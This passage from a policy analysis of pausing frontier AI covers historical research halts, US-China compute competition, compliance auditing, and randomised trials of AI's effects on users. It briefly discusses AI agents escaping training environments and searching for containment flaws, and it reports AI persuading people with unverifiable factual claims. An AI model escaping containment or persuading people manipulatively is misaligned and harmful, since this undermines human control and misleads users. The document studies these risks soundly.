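The halt did not stop commercial competition either. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, while the halt was in force. Both inventors named in the application, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed the letter.

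### Bird flu and gain-of-function research

In late 2011, a US advisory board reviewed two papers describing H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. On 20 January 2012, the leaders of both research teams and their colleagues announced that they would stop such work for 60 days (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Flu researchers pause for thought*, 2012).

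The halt lasted a year. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, explain that the World Health Organization recommended extending it until national authorities had settled the safety conditions. Canada required the highest level of containment, while a Dutch commission accepted a strengthened version of the level below. Fouchier and his colleagues thought it unreasonable to wait for every country, so scientists would resume where their governments had approved the work and wait elsewhere.

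Both papers came out in full during the halt, so it did not keep their methods secret. *Freeze on mutant-flu research set to thaw* (Butler, 2012) reported fears that more laboratories would take up the work afterwards and multiply the risk of an accident. This would be a kind of overhang, in which knowledge spreads during a halt and more people use it once the halt ends. The researchers who most wanted to resume also decided when the halt was over, much as OpenAI did in 2026, although the flu researchers at least tied the restart to government approval.

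In October 2014, the US government stopped funding research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading between mammals. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, traces the decision to accidents at federal laboratories, which had shipped live anthrax by mistake and found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. The head of a funding agency could exempt research only if it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

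Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause halted 21 projects. The pause had no end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy. Developing the policy took two symposia, a contractor's analysis of risks and benefits, a report by the advisory board and more than a year of further work inside the government. The NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017. The new policy added a review by the health department, HHS, which later reported reviewing only three projects, two of which the pause had stopped.

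Nobody can observe how much the halt lowered the risk of a pandemic, but a calculation with an invented figure can illustrate how its benefit compares with that of the new review. If each project had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic, stopping 21 projects for 38 months would have prevented a 0.67% chance of one. If the new review halved the risk of the same projects after they resumed, it would match that benefit in a little over six years and then exceed it. A halt can therefore reduce risk more through the rules it leads to than through the accidents it prevents, if the rules work and last.

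However, Epstein points out that even the 2024 version of the rules covered only government-funded research. A private company could do the same experiments without this review.

### Nuclear tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. They could not agree on how to detect underground tests. In August 1960, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections, but the United States wanted 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet government feared inspectors would discover how much it had exaggerated its number of deliverable weapons.

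The halt was fragile throughout. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* (2011) describes weapons establishments pushing hard to resume testing and political tension that peaked when East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. On 31 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so the next day. The United States resumed underground testing within weeks. By the end of October, the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. A test series on that scale takes preparation, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing for it during the halt.

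Burr and Montford (2003) conclude in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that pressure for testing on both sides ended the halt and also shaped the 1963 treaty. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground, where the dispute over inspection had been hardest to resolve.

Of the four halts, this one had the most certain direct benefit, because for 34 months three countries released no fallout from new tests. France had not joined and tested its first bomb in 1960. The longer-term benefit is much less clear, because both superpowers tested heavily after the halt ended. They may have reached the 1963 treaty sooner because of the earlier talks, or because the new tests alarmed people.

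### Stopping before the capability exists

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might not recognise it, so it could spread unchecked among people, animals and plants. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reports that 38 prominent researchers warned against making one, when the ability to do so was probably at least a decade away. A later estimate in The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* is that making one would take 10 to 30 years and cost about half a billion dollars.

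In February 2025, at a meeting at Asilomar for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 conference there, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), several scientists who used to pursue mirror bacteria now oppose making them. The organisers write in Think Global Health that they know of no scientist who still aims to do so.

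Agreement on mirror bacteria was easier because they have few obvious uses and nobody has built a company around them. AI has enormous commercial value, and its developers already have most of what they need for the next model. Stopping early also has the drawback Bostrom identified for AI, because researchers can't study mirror bacteria that nobody has made.

Even in this favourable case, restraint is not yet binding. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, while Britain's research funder only added the subject to its guidance on potential misuse. Researchers continue to make mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. BBC Science Focus quotes a March 2026 finding by the United Nations' scientific advisory board that the ability to develop mirror life is growing.

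### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

The halt on recombinant DNA research ended in rules that scientists could work with and later relax. The field had few researchers, a funder with power over them, a question they could answer and an agreed way to restart.

Few organizations train frontier AI models, which would make a pause easier to negotiate but wouldn't remove the rivalry between them. The nuclear testing halt had just three participants and still collapsed. AI companies also have far more at stake commercially than the biologists of 1974, who were mostly academics.

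Recombinant DNA research and frontier AI differ most in how they are funded. The NIH paid for the vast majority of American recombinant DNA research, so it could enforce its guidelines by withholding money, and Congress never had to pass a law. Even companies that took no NIH money complied voluntarily, according to Imperiale and Casadevall. Private investors pay for frontier AI, so no public agency can stop a training run by refusing a grant. A government would need a licensing law or control over the chip supply, and either would be slower to arrange and harder to relax than a funder's guidelines.

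The scientists at Asilomar had to decide which containment suited each experiment, which they could do in a few days. An AI pause could address similar questions, such as whether agents can escape from a training environment, which OpenAI tested during its September halt. A pause is much less suited to determining whether the next model is safe, because nobody has agreed on what would answer that question. Containment is also harder to measure for AI, because an agent may search for flaws that its testers missed. A weakened bacterium doesn't search for ways out, so a survival rate of one in 100 million is a meaningful measure of its containment.

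AI developers could most easily copy how the 1974 moratorium ended. The letter that proposed it set a time for a decision, and the scientists at Asilomar then let most experiments resume, with the strictest containment for the riskiest. An AI pause could likewise end in steps, with outside tests before each step. Planners should expect delays. The bird flu halt lasted about six times as long as intended, and a six-month AI pause that overran by the same factor would last three years.

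### The trouble with famous cases

Asilomar is often cited as a precedent, including by the Future of Life Institute. The historian Luis Campos said in Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that it had become a "mythical sort of event". It became famous partly because scientists obeyed the call to stop and then agreed on how to start again, and people forget calls that nobody followed much more easily.

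An earlier attempt at restraint in recombinant DNA research was less successful. In 1971, Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*. A colleague objected, and Berg's laboratory gave up the experiment. By the summer of 1973, John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had cloned frog DNA in *E. coli* with Cohen and Boyer. The laboratory's restraint had prevented one experiment but had not held back the technique.

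The four famous halts are also only partly independent evidence, because three were in biology and two of those covered overlapping research on flu viruses. Only one of the four clearly succeeded, so nobody can tell which of its features were essential. A fairer study would take every published call to halt a line of research, count how many scientists complied, and compare what happened to the research and the risk. It would include the 2023 letter on AI, which no laboratory obeyed.

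## Evidence on whether a pause would hold

Nobody has the power over frontier AI that the National Institutes of Health had over gene splicing. A long pause would therefore depend on whether the companies and countries most tempted to keep training believed that the others had stopped. The halts of 2026 barely tested this because they lasted only a few weeks, which is too short for a rival to gain much.

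### How far behind the rivals are

Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that if they slow down by more, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). The size of the lead therefore limits how long the United States could pause alone.

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's broad capabilities index, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In a newer Epoch AI comparison, open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, trailed closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April with a score of 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. In November, the writer Dan Wang put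 the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

Some analysts report the gap between Chinese and American AI as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But a small average gap can hide a large one in cyberattack ability, the skill that matters most for safety. In July, British and American government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability,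 study shows* (2026).

When the leading models are improving fast, a model can score far below them and still be only a short time behind. In July, Britain's AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

On these figures, a six-month halt in the United States alone would use up most, and perhaps all, of the lead. The figures leave out models that companies use only internally, so the true lead could be longer or shorter. They also cover little of the other ways Chinese developers are competing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their choice of other goals partly to limits on their industry and partly to government policy.

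### Whether more chips make up for lost time

The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. In an October essay for the research group Forethought, Parrack argues that this advantage would survive a slowdown, and that the lead in months is the wrong thing to guard. Other estimates of the ratio are mostly similar. Wang's is seven to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses ten to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of capacity and China 12%, or about six to one. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 14.3 million American chips and 4.6 million Chinese ones for the end of 2025, which is only about three to one, but the gap in computing power is wider than the gap in chip numbers.

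Parrack estimates that a leading American company does research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart with less than a third of its computing power. This is close to a square-root rule, in which four times as many chips make research twice as fast. The rule gives a rough estimate of how long a seven-month lead would last under different limits. Suppose the Chinese company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities, like the example company in Larsen and Dean's proposal, and gets no help from American models.

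| American company's share for capabilities | Against one Chinese company | Against a Chinese project with four times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 64% (no limit) | Lead grows | 4.5 years |
| 19% | Lead grows slightly | 7 months |
| 15% | 6 years | 6 months |
| 5% | 15 months | 5 months |
| 0% (complete halt) | 7 months | 3.5 months |

Under a tight compute cap, an American company competing with a single Chinese company can give up more than three quarters of its research computing and still almost keep pace. Under a complete halt, it loses a month of lead every month. This favours slowing AI development over pausing it for any country that acts alone.

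The last column illustrates the first of three objections Parrack considers, that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. I invented the factor of four, and it matters a great deal.

Parrack's own figures are more reassuring. If China put half of all its computing power into research, each American frontier company could match that with a small fraction of its own computing power. Which assessment is right depends on how much of China's computing power its leading company already controls, because pooling adds little if that share is large.

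Parrack's second objection is that export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips, might fail while the United States slows down. Some chips already get past the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is 100,000 chips, or about 2% of the Chinese total in the CSIS projection. A change in US policy could matter more than smuggling. President Trump announced in December 2025 that his administration would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, according to Brookings. Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon, because the most advanced chips require a machine that only one Dutch company makes. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China's main chipmaker will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028.

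The remaining objection is that the United States might misjudge the slowdown and fall behind. Under the square-root rule, a company three months behind could return to full speed and catch up in about three and a half months. The catch-up would fail if the new leader's AI were already speeding up its own research. Parrack adds that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many of them, enough for several AI defenders against every attacker. This helps against hacking by a rival state, but much less if the danger is loss of control, because the defenders might be the models that nobody can control.

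The 1.9 figure implies that American companies' lead should have grown by about ten months a year, but Epoch AI's measurements show no such growth. Either extra chips help less than Parrack thinks, or Chinese companies get a lot of help from American work. They can read published research, steal secrets, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Parrack warns that theft could eliminate the lead overnight, and counts time to improve security as a benefit of pacing.

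If copying explains the puzzle, an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal, as Lifland and colleagues argue. *America First*, a Substack post, extends the argument to open models from the rest of the world. But copying only helps a follower catch up. If the slowdown lasted long enough for China to draw level, China would have to rely on its own research, and the United States would have used up its lead.

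The AI Futures Project therefore treats a US-only slowdown as a first step. It thinks the government could require one today with little preparation, but should move to an international agreement "the earlier the better". This seems right even on Parrack's optimistic figures, because few of the assumptions behind the table are likely to hold for the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary.

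### Checking compliance

If each side would prefer to pause provided the other does too, the main obstacle is finding out whether the other has stopped. Larsen and Dean propose a system of audited disclosures. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long and with what data. Staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it had labelled as non-capabilities work. An independent auditor would check all this, and Larsen and Dean want false reports to eventually carry legal penalties.

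Larsen and Dean concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to hide or mislabel work. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. Nobody has tested this design estimate on a real company. If it means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities might really be using 21%. Going by the square-root rule, its research would then be about 18% faster than the cap was meant to allow. An error of that size would weaken the cap but not make it useless.

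Defining capabilities work may cause more trouble than the logging. Larsen and Dean count any job that improves capabilities at all as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety, and admit there are many edge cases. Lifland and colleagues suggest avoiding the dispute by reserving some computing power for safety research and requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from that research. A company would gain little from secretly using the reserved computing power to improve its models if its competitors could read the work.

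A complete halt is simpler to check than a cap. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, so any large training job an auditor found would be a violation. But auditors hired under American law can't inspect a data centre in China.

To verify a pause between countries, inspectors would probably start by counting chips. Frontier training needs many chips, few factories make them, and large data centres are hard to hide. The count has to be fairly complete, however, and the smuggling through Malaysia shows how chips can go missing from official figures. Better algorithms also let a country do more with the chips it keeps.

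The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty in 2025 that combines chip counts with inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require countries to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor its use. Countries could also demand inspections of suspected secret sites. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵, about 20 times the limit, so the ban is far stricter than a pause on frontier runs.

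The threshold of 16 chips is meant to ensure that a hidden cluster below it could not do much harm alone. By a rough calculation, 16 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about five years to reach the limit on training. The threshold seems extreme, and enforcing it would require inspecting universities and small companies, when a dispute over inspections was enough to stall the nuclear test ban.

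### What governments have said

Two days after the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed pacing in September, TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, a news feature that shares its title with the employees' statement, described hostile reactions in both capitals. Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". He also blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. The White House has since become more open to oversight, and its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps such as embedded evaluators, but these fall far short of ordering a pause.

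The Chinese government called the companies' proposal "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson responding to an essay in which Amodei called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world, said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Chinese officials have an obvious reason to distrust an offer of a joint slowdown from people who also want to keep China behind. Anthropic has argued that engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed if the United States defends its advantage in computing power. That may be true, since a country that is far behind gains less from racing. But a pause that preserved the American lead would look to China much like an export control.

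The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account, the countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this.

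None of these commitments limits training or lets anyone inspect a data centre. The incident channel may be the most useful, because an agent that escapes in one country can attack computers in the other, and both governments would want to know that the attack was an accident. If they use the channel honestly for small incidents, each will have some reason to believe the other about larger ones.

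### What opinion can show

The American public has favoured slowing AI since the first proposal, though the level of support depends on the question. In April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about a pause on AI research. It estimated that 51% of the public supported one, 25% opposed it and 20% were neutral. YouGov polls that month, using several wordings, found support of 58% to 61%. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults. About 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for such a ban, and in this question it did not ask people to weigh a delay against falling behind China.

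AI researchers were more divided. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Among those asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's long-term future, about 35% chose a slower speed, 27% the current speed and 38% a faster one. They were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so the question measured support for a slowdown that everyone joined. The "current speed" was that of 2023, and many of the same researchers might answer differently now.

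*Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, is in one way stronger evidence, because the signatories know the technology and might lose money from a slowdown. They include Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan, and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines. But the signatories are self-selected, and many thousands of their colleagues did not sign, so the count doesn't show what most employees think. The signatories also call only for "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" development, which is less than a pause.

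The signatories disagreed about how to proceed. Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence, commented that the plan works only if countries carry it out together, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training within weeks, but the pauses were too short to disprove Gao's claim.

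Public opinion affects whether a pause would hold because governments are less likely to adopt an unpopular rule and more likely to abandon one that voters have turned against. Support in principle may not survive several months of higher prices, delayed products or news of Chinese progress, so a better poll for this purpose would ask the same people again after such a period. Polls can't show whether a pause reduces risk, because that depends on how fast safety work makes the next model safer, which polls can't measure.

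### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, a former Trump official, suspects the companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. After the September announcements, he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, writing that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The steps Anthropic has since taken alone only partly meet this challenge, because by Lifland's estimates they set it back days or weeks.

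Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic, which was already ahead. The plan would make competitors adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can restrain a company. Banks tolerate resident supervisors because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf predicts that an evaluator who works beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there, and that the result may resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain Enron.

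Compute caps raise the same suspicion. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the share of chips that serve customers rises from 19% to 51% under a cap. A company with more customers than it can serve might therefore earn more, and would worry less about a smaller competitor overtaking it. The cap could still be a good idea, since a rule can protect the public while benefiting the company that proposed it, and companies are more likely to obey a rule that makes them money. But the company's possible gain is a good reason for someone else to write the details, and for governments to hire the auditors and give them powers that a company can't revoke.

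Leicht also warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that resuming later may be worse than continuing now. A pause could end with China closer behind, a larger overhang and less trust between the companies. If it collapses because one side catches the other cheating, everyone will restart at once instead of in steps, with a strong reason to skip the safety work they stopped to do.

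## Randomised experiments with people who use AI

If a pause had to be short, it matters how much people could learn about AI's effects before it ended. The best evidence on how AI affects its users comes from randomised experiments, in which researchers choose at random who uses AI and how. The largest have had tens of thousands of participants, though usually for only a few minutes each.

### What a lottery can and cannot show

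Suppose a researcher wants to know whether chatbots make people lonely. Comparing users with non-users won't settle it, because lonely people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. If a lottery decides who uses one, the two groups start out about equally lonely, old, rich and sociable, and about equal in traits nobody thought to measure. Chance differences remain, but they shrink as the groups grow. If one group later becomes lonelier than the other by more than chance can explain, the chatbot is the cause.

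But the lottery doesn't show what happens when everyone uses a chatbot. Let Y(a, s) be the average loneliness of people whose own use is a (1 for users, 0 for everyone else) when a share s of the people around them use one. A trial estimates

Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)

for whatever s happens to be at the time. The effect on a whole society is

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

The two differ because of interference. In an invented example, using a chatbot adds 1 point to a person's loneliness, and having friends who all use one adds another 3 because they call less often. A perfect trial would find an effect of 1 point, but a society where everyone used chatbots would be 4 points lonelier. A trial can also overstate the effect on society, as it did with the application letters in the imaginary town.

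How much this matters depends on the harm. A student who learns less algebra has lost something whatever the rest of the class does, but an election's outcome depends on what the whole electorate reads, hears and argues about.

### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss politics with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model was instructed to argue for a given position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The conversations moved participants about 9 points towards the model's position, compared with people who had no such conversation.

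Some of these models were trained with over 10,000 times as much computation as others, so the trial also tested whether the effects of small models can be used to predict those of large ones. Each tenfold increase in computation added about 1.6 points of persuasion. If the trend holds, a model trained with 100 times as much computation as the largest model of early 2025 would be only about 3.2 points more persuasive.

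However, changes developers made after pretraining mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size and dated August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also took a small open-weight model and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A trend across sizes therefore predicts the next model's persuasiveness only if developers change nothing else, and halting the largest training runs would do little to stop AI from becoming more persuasive.

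A newer trial, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. AI was still 4.6 points more persuasive. It lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. In both trials, the most persuasive conversations made the most factual claims, and in the newer one participants were largely unable to tell which claims were accurate.

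When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would have been hard to predict from a shorter follow-up. In the 2025 trial, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the 12.9-point effect had kept fading at that monthly rate, practically nothing would have been left after ten months. If it had stopped fading after the first month, about 5 points would have been left.

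These trials differ from a political campaign mainly in that no rival campaign, newspaper or friend could reply. Participants were paid to chat for a quarter of an hour. If one voter in ten had such a conversation, average agreement among all voters would shift by about 1.3 points at first and 0.2 points ten months later, and a rival's AI might cancel even that. However, people may talk to chatbots every day for years, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a gap in the evidence.

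### Emotional dependence and loneliness

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

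People who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how long people talked. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose loneliness was growing for other reasons might well have talked for longer. They did randomly assign people to voice or text. For the same amount of use, people with a voice chatbot scored only about 0.1 points lower for dependence, on a five-point scale, than people who typed, and this advantage disappeared with heavy use. Every participant had a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether a slight fall in loneliness over the month came from ChatGPT or from something like the holidays.

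Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomised the chatbot's personality instead. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They then assigned each of 2,028 adults in the UK to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks.

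In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Yet participants with a warm chatbot felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than those with a cold one, and were about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Their emotional and social health was no better. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the chatbot's warmth made no significant difference to interest in a companion a month later. A one-session trial would therefore have shown that people find a warm chatbot more engaging, but missed the attachment that developed over repeated sessions.

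Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version and weaker with the warmest. Extrapolating from mild to extreme warmth would therefore have given the wrong answer, even with the same people and the same model. The model was far smaller than the leading ones, and extreme warmth from a more capable chatbot might not put people off.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked more than 30 AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. Taking AI away provided a comparison that Fang's trial lacked. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Among the 442 people who answered a final survey two weeks after the block ended, a difference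 in loneliness remained. Mood and general well-being did not change measurably.

This is a small effect, but it came from people who used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks. Some of them said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. The people they asked could still use AI. If everyone stopped using it, people would also receive more requests for help, and the effect on loneliness might be several times larger. It might not grow, though, if people got tired of being asked.

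A trial of two or four weeks is also very short for studying a relationship. Longer studies usually don't assign people at random. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot companions, for about a year. Only 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second survey. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, but without random assignment it is hard to know which caused the other.

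### Learning

Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutor designed to guide them through each problem, and some without AI. According to the website Live in the Future, the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%.

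Bastani and colleagues then gave the students an exam without AI. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had one. While using it, they had often just copied its answers. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm.

Both chatbots ran on the same model, so the harm came mostly from the design of the product. A pause in training would not have prevented it, but a rule about what schools may give students could have. FutureEd quotes a researcher who fears that similar "cognitive surrender" is happening in writing and science, but a trial in one subject can't show whether it is.

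GPT-4 is also an old model, and the experiment didn't change the school system. If all students relied on AI, teachers might move written work into the classroom and examiners might change their questions. They might also fail to notice a decline in learning, because in a class graded on a curve, a decline that affects everybody equally doesn't show up in the grades. The 17% measures how well students manage without AI, and whether that matters in adult life depends on how often they will have to work without it.

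### Work

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintain open-source software and had them list 246 tasks from their own projects. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) emphasises that these were real tasks, whereas most earlier trials had used artificial ones. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

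METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. This time AI seemed to help. Returning programmers took 18% less time with it and new ones 4% less, although both results were compatible with no effect. These figures gave the speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 that METR considered too low.

The trial had developed a selection problem that more participants wouldn't have solved. METR reported in February 2026 that a growing share of programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done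 without AI.

For example, suppose AI saves 5% of the time on six out of ten tasks and 50% on the other four, and all ten would take equally long without it. The saving across all ten is 23%. If programmers submit only the first six, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5%, however carefully they run the trial.

A trial that assigns access to AI by lottery needs participants who will accept going without it, and such people become rarer as AI becomes more useful. The trial by Zhao and colleagues had a milder form of this problem, because only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could join. The most dependent users, who would have been the most interesting to study, probably stayed away. Randomised trials of AI may therefore work best before people rely on it much, which is also when its effects on society are smallest.

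The alternatives also have drawbacks. In a survey METR published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. METR suspects that such estimates are too high, and its own staff gave the lowest ones. METR is also considering shorter, better-paid trials, and trials in which everyone is assigned the same task. Assigning the task prevents participants from holding back the tasks that AI does best, but it gives up the realism that made the first trial valuable.

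Even a perfect estimate would cover only the effect on individual programmers. If all programmers worked faster, their colleagues would have more code to review, clients might demand more for the same price, and employers might hire fewer beginners. None of this can happen in a trial with 57 people spread over 143 projects.

### Dangerous skills

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They attempted tasks that imitate part of the work of making a virus. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

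This is only partly reassuring. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Combining all the tasks, the researchers' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial therefore makes a very large average effect unlikely for the models of mid-2025, but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

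An easier and more artificial test produced a much more alarming result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and solved problems on a computer, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies are compatible because knowing what to do in a laboratory is different from being able to do it. But a government that had seen only the computer test would probably have overestimated the danger.

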